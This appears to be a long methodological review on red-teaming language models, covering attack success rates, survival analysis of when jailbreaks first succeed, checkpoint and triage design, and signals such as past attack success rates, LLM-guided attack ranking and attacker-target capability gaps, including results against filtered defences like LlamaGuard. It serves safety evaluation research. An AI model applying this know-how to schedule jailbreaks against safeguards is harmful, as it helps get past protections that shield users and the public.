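# Early signals that predict which red-teaming efforts will find failures

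## What an early signal is and how to test whether it predicts

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find out where it fails. AI developers adopted the practice from computer security. They and outside evaluators now use it to look for anything a model should not do, from reciting copyrighted text to explaining how to build a weapon. Much of the research is about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

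The target model is the model under attack, together with any filters around it. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether a response counts as a failure. The usual summary of the results is the attack success rate (ASR). The name is a little misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ASR is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds, not the share of attacks that succeed. A request commonly counts as a success if any one attempt on it works, so a method that first succeeds on its tenth try scores the same as one that succeeds on its first.

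An effort here means one line of attack that the evaluator can continue or stop, such as one attack method applied to one harmful request on one model. Efforts cost money, and calls to the target model are a convenient measure of that cost. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for counting calls: every attack has to query the target, providers limit queries and may suspend accounts that send hostile ones, and anyone can count queries, whereas outsiders can't see the computation inside a closed model. But this count leaves out some costs, such as running other models to prepare the attack. In the paper's comparison, the automated attack that needed the fewest target calls relied on a second model that rewrote its prompts many times beforehand.

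No evaluator can afford to run every possible effort. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI. They calculated that these combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, and they built 1,500. Running those 1,500 on all 360 of their harmful requests and four models would have taken 2.16 million efforts, which they considered too expensive. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and abandoned one campaign because of its cost.

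An early signal is anything the evaluator can measure before an effort starts, or soon after, and use to predict whether it will succeed later. Examples are the attack's past success rate and a judge's score after a few turns of conversation. Triage means using such signals to decide which efforts to continue and which to stop, and the checkpoint is when the evaluator makes that decision. Timm and colleagues used a small trial as their signal. They ran each attack on eight requests from each of five domains of harm, such as biological weapons or hacking. They continued testing an attack on a model in a given domain only if it had worked on at least four of the eight requests. The next tests used 24 new requests and then the full set of 72.

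### Three aims that triage serves unequally

Often a red team wants to find as many distinct failures as possible, so that developers can fix them. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the primary objective of existing practice as a view of a system's entire "harm surface". Triage is most useful for this goal, because a failure counts however the team found it, and moving calls from hopeless efforts to promising ones increases the number found. However, a team that follows a signal favouring one proven attack may find the same weakness repeatedly instead of distinct failures.

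Estimating how often a model fails is a different task from finding failures. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming as an "existence proof", which yields examples, from red-teaming as measurement, which yields a rate. A rate is meaningful only if the evaluator can say which attacks and requests it covers, and using a signal to select them changes that population. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and 18 of them worked against Gemini 3.1 Pro on at least three quarters of the requests in at least one domain. An experienced red-teamer assembled 500 attacks from the same building blocks, and 231 met that threshold. The expert's judgement is a signal available before any attack starts, and it raised the yield from 1.8% to 46%. But the 46% applies to the attacks the expert chose, so only the random pool supports an estimate for the larger space of attacks.

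Ruling out a severe failure is harder still. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, classes an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Even one such attack may be unacceptable. Yet *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) observes that it is often unclear how to find failures that emerge only in rare or critical situations. Evaluators tune signals on failures they have already seen, so an effort that would expose an unfamiliar kind of failure can easily get a low score, and triage then stops it.

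A clean result after triage therefore covers only the efforts that ran. Timm and colleagues found no broadly effective jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, and they reported this as a lower bound on the cost of finding one. That caution was sensible because they had left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which cost too much to run at scale. Franco ran two families of these adaptive attacks on the same model and confirmed 570 harmful responses. The two results do not conflict, because Franco's standard was looser (one harmful response sufficed) and the requests covered a much wider range of harms. But they show how much a finding of no jailbreaks depends on which attacks the evaluator could afford to run.

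### What the signal has to predict

The simplest outcome is success within a budget. For request i, let s_i(B) equal 1 if, within B calls, the attack draws at least one response that the judge counts as a failure, and 0 otherwise. He et al. define ASR@B as the average of s_i(B) over all requests.

Both B and the judge are part of this definition. If each call succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K calls is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses p = 0.01 as an illustration, which gives a 1% chance after one call and about 60% after 90. An effort that looks like a failure at ten calls may be a success at a hundred. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of calls. On one model, He and colleagues found that a tree-search attack had a higher success rate than repeated random sampling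 at five calls (60.5% vs. 43.5%) but a lower one at 100 (91.5% vs. 96.0%).

Changing the judge can have an even larger effect. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when the judge only checked that the answer contained no refusal phrases, and in 4 of 150 when a language model graded the answers. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, found a similar drop for an attack spread over a conversation, whose ASR on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three judges had to agree. A signal that predicts success under one judge may therefore be a poor predictor under another.

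A more detailed outcome is the number of calls to the first success. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) treats red-teaming as a wait for the first jailbreak under a limited budget, and applies survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. Survival analysis suits the data because an unsuccessful effort has no known waiting time. After 100 failed calls, the evaluator knows only that success would take more than 100, if it came at all. Those 100 calls count toward the total used, but recording 100 as the waiting time would be wrong.

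Evaluators can also try to predict severity, for instance how many of the eight target questions an attack will eventually answer.

### Scoring the prediction

Suppose an evaluator starts 100 efforts, reads a signal at the checkpoint, and then runs all 100 to the full budget anyway to see how good the signal was. Ten succeed. Had the evaluator continued only the 30 efforts with the best signal, the outcome would have been this:

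| | Would succeed | Would not succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Stopped | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall is the share of all successes that triage keeps, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of continued efforts that succeed, here 8 of 30, or 27%. A random 30 would contain 3 successes on average, and eight or more less than once in a thousand draws, so the signal is clearly better than chance. But ten successes are too few to estimate precisely how much better it is, and the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 49% to 94%.

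The evaluator's budget sets the number 30, so the 80% is recall at a fixed budget, which is the score closest to the actual decision. Reading the signal also uses calls. If the checkpoint comes after 10 calls and the full budget is 100 calls per effort, triage uses up to 100 × 10 + 30 × 90 = 3,700 calls, compared with 10,000 for running every effort to the end. The same 3,700 calls could run 37 randomly chosen efforts to the end, which would find 3.7 successes on average. This is a fairer baseline than the 3 successes expected from 30 random efforts, because it accounts for the calls used to read the signal.

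Precision also depends on how common successes are. On a better defended model, where only 1 effort in 100 would succeed, a signal with the same recall and false alarm rate would have a precision of about 3%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen non-success. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the signal tends to rank successes lower. As *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, AUROC does not require a cut-off, though it is undefined when every case has the same outcome. Its weakness is that it averages over cut-offs nobody would use. The example has 10 successes and 90 non-successes, which make 900 pairs. The table shows that the signal orders 544 of these pairs correctly and 44 wrongly. The other 312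 depend on the order inside each group, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95 with the same recall of 80%. A high AUROC also does not guarantee good recall. If the evaluator could continue only five efforts, and the signal ranked five non-successes first and all ten successes next, the AUROC would be 0.94 but the recall would be zero.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in real systems. It studied detectors that read a model's internal state to spot jailbreak prompts, a related task with the same arithmetic. On Llama 3, one detector separated one family of attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.918, but caught only 0.2% of that family at a cut-off meant to allow false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts. On Llama 2, detection of the same family rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because most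 of the attacks scored just below the stricter cut-off. The paper recommends reporting detection separately for each attack family at a stated false-alarm rate, and recall in triage should be reported the same way.

The usual score for graded outcomes such as severity is the Spearman rank correlation. The evaluator ranks the efforts by the signal and again by the outcome, then correlates the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an effort's two ranks and n is the number of efforts. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they have no consistent relation, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The measure also works for groups of efforts. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of random and expert attacks across ten pairings of a model with a domain and found ρ = 0.93. The random attacks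 therefore predicted quite well where expert attacks would succeed most often, at least for the two models in those pairings.

However, the expert's attacks succeeded far more often, and a rank correlation ignores how high the success rates are. Calibration takes this into account. A signal is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the efforts to which it assigns a 20% chance of success do succeed. An evaluator doesn't need calibration to pick the best 30, but does need it to estimate a failure rate or decide whether the next 90 calls are worth their price.

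How much the evaluator loses depends on what the two missed failures were. If they repeat weaknesses that the other eight had exposed, the evaluator has lost almost nothing. If they are the only two that involve biological weapons, recall is 80% overall but zero for the failures that matter most. An evaluator who wants a failure rate will also get the wrong one. The true rate is 10%, but the estimate is 27% if it covers only the continued efforts and 8% if it counts the stopped ones as harmless.

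### Testing on the right efforts

The evaluator in the example could count the missed failures only because all 100 efforts ran to the full budget. In ordinary triage, the 70 stopped efforts have no final outcome, so all the known successes are among the continued efforts, and recall appears to be 100% however poor the signal is. A fair test has to run either all efforts or a random selection of them to the end, regardless of their signals. During live work, random audits of stopped efforts serve the same purpose.

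Published data often lack outcomes for the cases a screen rejected. Timm and colleagues used a lenient screen that required four successes in eight requests. An attack that truly works on 75% of a domain's requests would fail it only about 3% of the time, if the eight requests behave like random draws. The data cannot confirm this calculation, because no attack that failed the screen was run on the full set for that model and domain. Franco's study has a similar gap. A panel of five judge models re-examined only the responses that a first scorer had flagged as successes. The panel could remove false positives but could not recover successes the scorer had missed, so Franco presents the rates as lower bounds.

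Full-budget tests need many attempts when successes are rare. Franco's static disguises, such as encoding a request in a cipher, worked on Fable 5 in 17 of 46,956 attempts. At that rate, an evaluator would need roughly 28,000 attempts to collect the ten successes in the example. Testing the signal on weaker models or familiar attacks, where successes are plentiful, would take fewer attempts, but the result may not carry over to cases where successes are rare.

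A signal that predicts whether known attack methods will succeed often fails on new ones. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether a jailbreak would succeed. For attack methods that appeared in the training data, accuracy exceeded 80% on three of five models. They then took the ten most successful methods, trained on nine at a time, and tested on the tenth. Accuracy often fell below random guessing, though one model with little safety training was an exception.

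A change in the target can also make a signal less predictive. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ranked thirty attacks by their success on one set of requests, then tried them in that order on another set. Against GPT-5.2, this produced a success within five attempts for 77% of requests. Adding a safety filter reduced that to 19%, partly because the filter made attacks harder in general, but also because the ranking was less suited to the filtered target. A method that used a language model's suggestions and revised the order as results came in reached 34.6% with the same thirty attacks.

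The evaluator should therefore hold back whole attack methods and whole models, not just separate test requests, and fix the signal, the checkpoint and the cut-off before looking at the test results. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) shows how to hold back models. It trained a predictor of ASR on 50 of 79 models, tested it on the other 29, and repeated this over 200 random splits so that the result would not depend on one lucky split.

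Cut-offs need to be checked separately. When Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of prompts, its false-alarm rate on prompts from real users was between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. A triage rule that continues every effort above a fixed score could likewise continue more efforts than the budget allows. Continuing only the 30 highest-scoring efforts avoids this problem, though on a new target the scores may rank the wrong efforts highest.

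## When failures appear: early, late, and after the ranking has changed

The example in the last section placed its checkpoint after 10 of 100 calls. Whether that is a good choice depends on when efforts succeed. If nearly all successes come within the first ten calls, the evaluator can stop every effort there without using a signal. If many come later, stopping at ten loses them, unless the evaluator can use a signal to identify the efforts that would still succeed. So the evaluator first needs to record the call on which each effort succeeds.

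### Survival and hazard

Let T be the number of that call. The survival function S(t) = Pr(T > t) is the share of efforts that have not succeeded after t calls. The name comes from medicine, where the event being timed is usually a death. ASR@B equals 1 − S(B), so a plot of success against budget is the survival curve turned upside down.

The hazard is the chance that an effort first succeeds on call t, given that every earlier call failed: h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t), where T is the call of the first success. The chance that all of the first t calls fail is S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)). Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied these definitions to a milder kind of failure. They studied 36,951 turns of conversation in which nine models came under pressure to give up a correct answer. Some conversations reached the eight-turn limit with the answer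 intact, so their waiting time is unknown. Statisticians call these conversations right-censored.

A red-teaming effort that ends without success is also right-censored, whether it used up its budget or stopped sooner because, for instance, a server crashed or the provider suspended the account. *Helpful to a Fault* includes such efforts by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method. For each call k, the estimator divides the number of efforts that first succeed on that call, d_k, by the number still running just before it, n_k. Multiplying the factors (1 − d_k/n_k) gives the survival curve. In an example with 100 efforts, 5 succeed within ten calls, and a crash then ends 45 of the others. The remaining 50 run to 20 calls, and 5 more succeed. Dividing 10 successes by 100 efforts gives 10%, but this treats the 45 as failures. The estimator gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%.

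That answer is right only if the crash hit efforts at random. Triage stops the efforts that look least likely to succeed. If the evaluator had stopped the 45 because their early signals were poor, and those signals predicted success accurately, the true figure would be close to 10% and the estimator would overstate it. Survival curves should therefore come from efforts that ran without triage.

### Evidence for early success

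*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that successes come quickly. One of its attacks is a tree search, in which a model writes several candidate prompts, scores the target's replies and develops the most promising candidates further. The first step of the search produced 247 of 477 successes (52%) on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 (54%) on Fable 5.1, a later version. Franco concludes that additional steps gain the attacker little. These totals differ from the 393 and 685 successes that the study's judges confirmed for the same attack, so they must have been counted differently.

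However, the search could take only three steps, so no success could come late. If the chance of success had been the same at every step, the first would still have produced about a third of the successes. The observed share was higher because the chance of success fell after the first step. On Fable 5, the attack succeeded on 3.2% of the 7,826 requests at the first step and on about 1.5% of the remaining requests at each of the next two. The data don't cover later steps. A second attack in the study, which repeatedly rewrites one prompt, is better evidence because it could run for 12 iterations. Its successes against Opus 4.8 were more spread out but still concentrated in the first two iterations.

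### Evidence for late success

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, found a very different pattern. In each of their benchmark's 21 tasks for AI agents, the attacker controls part of the material, such as a vendor's answer to a questionnaire. An attacker model gets up to 15 rounds and sees the target's earlier replies. The target starts afresh every round, so each round is one call. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as attacker and as target, with five efforts per attacker-target pair on each task, or 945 in all.

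When only the first round counted, the success rates against the three targets were 0%, 0% and 1.0%. Over 15 rounds they were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues, for the machine-learning conference ICML, gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.) The published counts are detailed enough to work out the hazard:

| Rounds | Efforts still open at the start | First successes | Average hazard per round | Survival at the end |
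|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 945 | 3 | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 2–3 | 942 | 32 | 1.7% | 96.3% |
| 4–5 | 910 | 13 | 0.7% | 94.9% |
| 6–10 | 897 | 37 | 0.8% | 91.0% |
| 11–15 | 860 | 23 | 0.5% | 88.6% |

Thirteen efforts ended early for technical reasons, and the table counts them as unsuccessful. If all 13 had succeeded, the number of successful efforts would be 121 instead of 108.

The hazard peaks in rounds 2 and 3 but stays well above zero afterwards, and 60 of the 108 successes came after round 5. These later successes did not take many more calls each. The first five rounds used about 4,600 calls, or 96 per success, and the last ten used about 8,600, or 143 per success.

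The first round is weak because the attacker has no reply to learn from yet. On three of the tasks, Jain and colleagues compared attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies with attackers that could not. Both kinds had 15 attempts. Attackers with the history succeeded in 13 of 36 efforts, and those without it never succeeded. The researchers also revised the benchmark's tasks, partly so that successes would emerge over several rounds, so late success may be less common elsewhere.

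In the same data, a short maximum budget makes success look early. With a limit of five rounds, 35 of the 48 successes (73%) would have come in the first three. With a limit of 15, the same 35 are only 32% of the total, and a longer limit would probably lower that share further, because the success rate was still rising at round 15. The hazard in round 3 does not depend on the limit, so anyone reporting that an attack succeeds early should give the hazard, or at least the number of efforts still open at each step.

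How early a failure appears also depends on the unit of time. *Helpful to a Fault* counts strategies rather than calls. One model wrote strategies for getting an AI agent to carry out a harmful task, and another pursued each strategy in a conversation of up to ten turns. For each of 176 prompts, the test stopped at the first success or after ten strategies. Agents were scored from 0 to 100 on how much of the harmful task they completed, and the average across five target agents was 46.1 with five strategies and 50.4 with ten. The first five strategies therefore account for about nine tenths of the final score, but they can take as many as 50 turns.

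### Why the hazard falls

A falling hazard can mean that an attack is becoming less effective, or only that the easy efforts have already succeeded and left the pool. Suppose 20 of 100 efforts are easy, with a 50% chance of success on every call, and the other 80 are hard, with a 1% chance. The hazard is 10.8% on the first call. By the eleventh, almost all the easy efforts have succeeded and the hazard is 1%, though no individual effort has become less likely to succeed. The expected number of successes rises from 28 after ten calls to 71 after 100, so about 60% of them come after the tenth call.

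Real attacks behave much the same way. He and colleagues ran repeated random sampling and a tree search against five target models, with 100 harmful requests for each. The table shows the success rate at the end of each interval and the average hazard within it, calculated from their results.

| Calls | Sampling: ASR | Sampling: hazard per call | Tree search: ASR | Tree search: hazard per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
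| 1 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| 2–5 | 27.2% | 5.4% | 36.4% | 6.6% |
| 6–10 | 38.4% | 3.3% | 45.2% | 2.9% |
| 11–30 | 59.6% | 2.1% | 59.6% | 1.5% |
| 31–50 | 68.8% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 0.8% |
| 51–100 | 78.6% | 0.8% | 71.6% | 0.4% |

Random sampling does not use the target's replies. Each call sends a new random variant of the request, drawn in the same way as the last, so for a given request and target the hundredth call is as likely to succeed as the first. The hazard still falls to about a twelfth of its starting value. Almost all of that decline must come from easy requests succeeding early and leaving the pool. Just over half of the attack's successes came after the tenth call.

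Selection of this kind can also look like a change in the target. Li and colleagues found that an abrupt change from one prompt to the next raised the hazard, while a large total amount of change over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard. They suggest that the models adapt. But a conversation that has lasted through many abrupt changes probably involves a question on which the model is hard to sway, which could produce the same result without adaptation.

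Persistence is sometimes useless. He et al. also tested attacks with a fixed set of five or eight templates. Once such an attack has tried the last template, it has nothing new to send and the hazard is zero. An attacker model that keeps repeating its ideas may approach zero hazard more gradually.

Repeating the same efforts several times helps to tell these cases apart. If a request first succeeds on call 80 in one run and call 5 in the next, its chance of success per call is probably steady and the timing was luck. If it succeeds late in every run, the attack probably depends on the earlier turns.

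Even when persistence works, the same calls may find more failures in other efforts. In the example with easy and hard efforts, there is one success for about every 29 calls made before an effort's tenth call, and one for every 100 made after it. An evaluator who only wants to find many failures and has plenty of similar untried efforts should start new ones, but one who has to determine whether particular requests can succeed has to keep going.

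### When the ranking changes

For the one target discussed in the last section, tree search led random sampling at five calls and trailed it at 100. The table shows the same reversal on average across five targets. The hazards cross before the success rates do. Sampling already has the higher hazard between the sixth and tenth calls, although tree search's success rate is still about seven points higher at the tenth.

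An evaluator who compared success rates after ten calls would keep the wrong attack. Of the requests that were still unsuccessful then, sampling succeeded on 65% by call 100 and tree search on 48%. The remaining calls should go to the attack that will find the most new failures, which the success rate so far does not measure.

Very early comparisons are riskier still. An attack that rewrites its prompt in response to the target's replies ranked last of eight after one call (0.8%), third after five (29.8%), and sixth after 100. Small gaps between attacks may be due to chance. When He et al. resampled the requests 2,000 times for two of the targets, the curves kept their general shape, but the confidence intervals of some attacks overlapped at individual budgets.

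Some summaries combine speed and final success in one number. He and colleagues report the average number of calls per request, counting a failed attack as the full 100 calls. This equals the area under the survival curve, S(0) + S(1) + … + S(99). On the single target from the last section, tree search averaged 16.2 calls and sampling 27.4. Across the 200 requests in that test, sampling used about 2,240 more calls and found nine more successes. *Helpful to a Fault* instead adds up the success rate after each strategy. An attack that reaches 50% with its first of ten strategies and then stays there scores 5, while one that reaches 50% only with its tenth scores 0.5. Both measures help compare whole runs, but neither shows where the hazards cross.

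Zhang and colleagues tested how multi-turn attacks respond to a tighter budget. They ran five attacks on 159 harmful requests and four target models, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. The success rate of an attack that escalates gradually along a fixed plan changed little, by between −3.2 and +5.0 points. The success rate of an attack that can restart with a new plan fell by between 16 and 31 points.

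Which of these two attacks did better depended on the budget, even when three judges had to agree on each success. The restarting attack led on all four targets with the generous budget but only on GPT-5 with the limited one. On Llama-3-70B, for example, its success rate fell from 79.3% to 59.1%, while the other attack's fell from 64.8% to 63.5%. The settings also changed between the two budgets, so shorter runs don't explain all of the change. A smaller budget cannot by itself raise a success rate by five points, so differences of that size may reflect the settings or chance.

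The ranking of target models can be more stable than the ranking of attacks. In *Helpful to a Fault*, the five targets kept broadly the same order however many strategies the attacker had tried. A short run may therefore be enough to show which model is weakest, even when it can't show which attack is best.

### Placing the checkpoint

To place a checkpoint, the evaluator needs a pilot: a random sample of efforts that run to the full budget without triage. For each effort, the evaluator records the call of the first success, or the call at which it ended and why. The survival curve then gives the chance that an effort still open at checkpoint c will succeed by the full budget B:

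Pr(success by B | none by c) = 1 − S(B)/S(c)

This is the base rate a signal has to beat. In Jain and colleagues' data, it is 11.1% after round 1, 8.0% after round 3 and 2.7% after round 10.

The best time for triage also depends on how many calls it could still save. After round 1 nearly the whole budget remains, but the target has replied only once, so there is little to base a signal on. After round 10 there is much more evidence, but even a perfect signal could save no more than the remaining 4,200 or so of the 13,200 calls. Round 3 looks like a better compromise, because the period of highest hazard is over, the attacker has seen three replies, and nearly four fifths of the calls remain. But stopping every open effort there would lose 73 of the 108 successes.

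The evaluator should test the signal only on efforts that are still open at the checkpoint. Including efforts that have already succeeded makes the signal look better at prediction than it is. For instance, a judge's score after round 3 would be high for an effort that succeeded in round 2.

Pilots often contain few late successes. The 2.7% above comes from 23 successes in 860 efforts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8% to 4.0%. That interval is too narrow, because efforts on the same task tend to have similar outcomes. One of the 21 tasks had 30 of the 108 successes, and six had none. A pilot with many different tasks is therefore more informative than one that repeats a few tasks many times.

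A checkpoint that suits one target may not suit another. Stopping after ten rounds would have missed 2 of the 25 successes against Opus 4.6, but 9 of the 30 against GPT-5.4 and 12 of the 53 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hazard can also vary by language, which *Helpful to a Fault* tested by comparing other languages with English on the same harmful task. The hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times as high as in English for Qwen3-Next, and the hazard in Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 times as high for Gemini 3 Flash. The statistical model behind these ratios assumes that they stay the same from the first strategy to the last. Li and colleagues found that this assumption failed for key predictors in their own data, and it cannot hold for two attacks whose hazards cross.

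If the pilot is large enough, the evaluator should therefore draw a separate curve for each attack family and target, and compare attacks by what each one adds after the checkpoint. A 15-round pilot has no data on round 50, so a longer budget requires either a longer pilot or one of the formulas, covered in a later section, for predicting success at larger budgets. The evaluator also doesn't have to rely on a single checkpoint, because the stopping rules discussed later repeat the decision as results come in.

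## Signals available before an attack starts: past results and cheap trial runs

A pilot like the one in the last section can use thousands of calls. Some signals need far fewer because the evaluator can get them before an effort begins. The evaluator can look at how often an attack worked in the past, ask a language model which attack suits a request, run a trivial test first, or compare the abilities of the attacking model and the target. Some of these signals indicate which target model is weakest, and others indicate which attack or request to try first.

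### Past success rates

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, from October 2026, is the most direct test of past results as a signal. In this study, also described in the first section, researchers ranked 30 attacks by their success rates on 50 harmful requests. They then tested the ranking on 100 other requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, making at most five attempts per request and stopping at the first success. The targets were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Google's Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2.

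They also ran GPT-5.2 with three defences, one at a time. Backtranslation infers the underlying request from the model's reply. SmoothLLM runs slightly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results. LlamaGuard is a separate model that classifies inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. The past success rates came from the undefended model.

The researchers compared four ways of ordering the attacks:

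- Past rates alone, which give the same order for every request.
- Past rates plus a language model's guess. GPT-4o reads the request, a description of the target and a description of each attack, then ranks all 30.
- Past rates plus live feedback. The results on each request change the order for the next one, through an updating rule called Thompson sampling.
- Past rates, GPT-4o's guess and live feedback together.

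The table gives the percentage of requests on which the first attempt succeeded, followed by the percentage on which any of the five did.

| Target | Past rates | Plus GPT-4o | Plus feedback | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 86.2 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59 / 90 | 59 / 90 | 49.8 / 87 | 55 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 44 / 79.8 |
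| GPT-5.2, Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 39 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2, SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27.6 / 55 |
| GPT-5.2, LlamaGuard | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 14 / 34.6 |

On undefended targets, past success rates alone work nearly as well as all the signals combined. The other signals add at most three percentage points to success after five attempts, which is three requests out of 100 and could be chance. Feedback lowers first-attempt success on the two weaker models, probably because Thompson sampling sometimes tries a less proven attack first.

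The researchers then removed the past rates, which made the fixed order random. On GPT-5.2, first-attempt success fell from 36% to 5%, and five-attempt success from 77% to 19%. The exact size of these drops is uncertain because the random baseline seems to rest on very few random orders. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, random ordering succeeded on 15% of requests after one attempt and 72% after three. If every request had received its own random order, three attempts would have succeeded on only about 40%. Different random orders could have given quite a different baseline. But past rates clearly help, since they raised first-attempt success by at least 31 percentage points on all three models.

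Live feedback made up for much of the loss. Without past rates, Thompson sampling still reached 40% on the first attempt against GPT-5.2 and 64% after five. An evaluator with no history for a new target can therefore build one while testing, if there are enough requests to learn from.

### A language model's guess

Without past success rates or feedback, GPT-4o's ranking succeeded on 20% of requests at the first attempt against GPT-5.2 and on 55% after five. It did better than random ordering but much worse than past success rates. The ranking was more useful as a supplement when GPT-5.2 had a defence. It raised first-attempt success from 12% to 31% against Backtranslation, and five-attempt success from 19% to 28% against LlamaGuard.

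GPT-4o can't have chosen attacks to suit these defences, because its instructions described only the target model. But it was told to put different kinds of attack near the top of the list, and that variety may have helped once the usual top choices stopped working.

The ranking is expensive, using 11,885 tokens per request on undefended GPT-5.2 (tokens are the word fragments by which providers charge). Together with feedback, it reduced the tokens used for the attacks from 3,535 to 2,446, and the average number of attempts from 2.60 to 2.40. About 90% of the ranking's input to GPT-4o came from a cache, which makes it cheaper, but even the remaining 1,200 or so tokens exceed the 1,089 saved. On an undefended target, the ranking is therefore worth using only if something else limits attempts, such as a provider's cap on queries. Against LlamaGuard, the combined method saved about 2,600 attack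 tokens and also found many more failures.

Any method that learns from feedback also depends on which requests come first. The researchers repeated the tests with five different orders of the requests. Five-attempt success varied by 2 to 8 points with Thompson sampling, but by no more than 2 points with the combined method. One reason is that feedback has little influence in the combined method. The attack that GPT-4o ranks in position j gets 31 − j points, to which the method adds

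ln((1 + successes) / (1 + failures))

An attack that has failed on all 19 requests it was tried on loses ln 20, or about three points, so it drops about three places. This makes the method stable but slow to correct a bad guess. Without past rates, it succeeded on the first attempt 32% of the time on GPT-5.2, compared with 40% for Thompson sampling alone.

### A trivial test run

The simplest trial is to send the harmful request with no attack. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested whether this predicts how well a model resists serious attacks. They ran six automated attacks on 33 open models with 300 harmful requests. Together the attacks sent each model 727 prompts per request, more than seven million in total, and a request counted as a success if any prompt worked.

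The researchers compared the attack results with those of three tests that need little computation. The first makes the plain request, the second supplies the beginning of the model's answer, and the third alters the numerical form in which the model receives the text. Across model families, plain requests ranked the models in almost the same order as the full set of attacks, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. The other two tests reached 0.79 and 0.90. On a high-end graphics processor, a plain request took about one second and the six attacks took 1,731 seconds. At those speeds, testing all 33 models would take under three hours with plain requests and nearly 4,800 hours with the attacks.

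The success rate of plain requests predicts how models will rank under attack, but not how often each will fail. Plain requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models where the attacks succeeded on almost every request. A model that complies with 2% of plain requests might therefore comply with half of them under attack, or with most.

Small samples are also uninformative when compliance rates are this low. A model that complies with 1% of plain requests has a 61% chance of refusing all 50 requests in a sample, but only a 5% chance of refusing all 300. If it complies with 0.1%, it will refuse all 300 about three times in four. Two robust models can therefore both score zero even if one is much weaker. Beyer and colleagues found that plain requests gave the best ranking only with 50 or more prompts, and they expect the number needed to grow as models become more robust.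 They also note that their models were small, with under ten billion parameters, and that other attacks might give a different order.

Plain requests are too weak to serve as a trial run for current frontier models. Timm and colleagues report that on chemistry and explosives, every model they tested refused almost every plain request. Yet 63 of their 1,000 random attacks worked broadly in at least one domain on Grok 4.5, and none did on Claude Fable 5, a difference that plain requests could hardly have revealed. A trial is informative only if it sometimes succeeds, so robust models need a stronger one, such as a random sample of simple attacks.

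### The capability gap

Many automated attacks use one language model to write prompts for another, so one might expect a capable attacker to beat a less capable target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They ran up to four attacks per pair on 50 harmful requests, with about 25 attempts per request, and kept the result of the best attack. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals to take part would not distort the results.

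Their measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. If the attacker answers a share a of the questions correctly and the target a share t, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line, logit(ASR) = kδ + b, which becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages. The medians were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these medians, an attacker that scores 62%, about the best in the study, should succeed on 51% of requests against a target that scores 50%. The predicted rate falls to 31% against an equally capable target and 9% against one that scores 80%.

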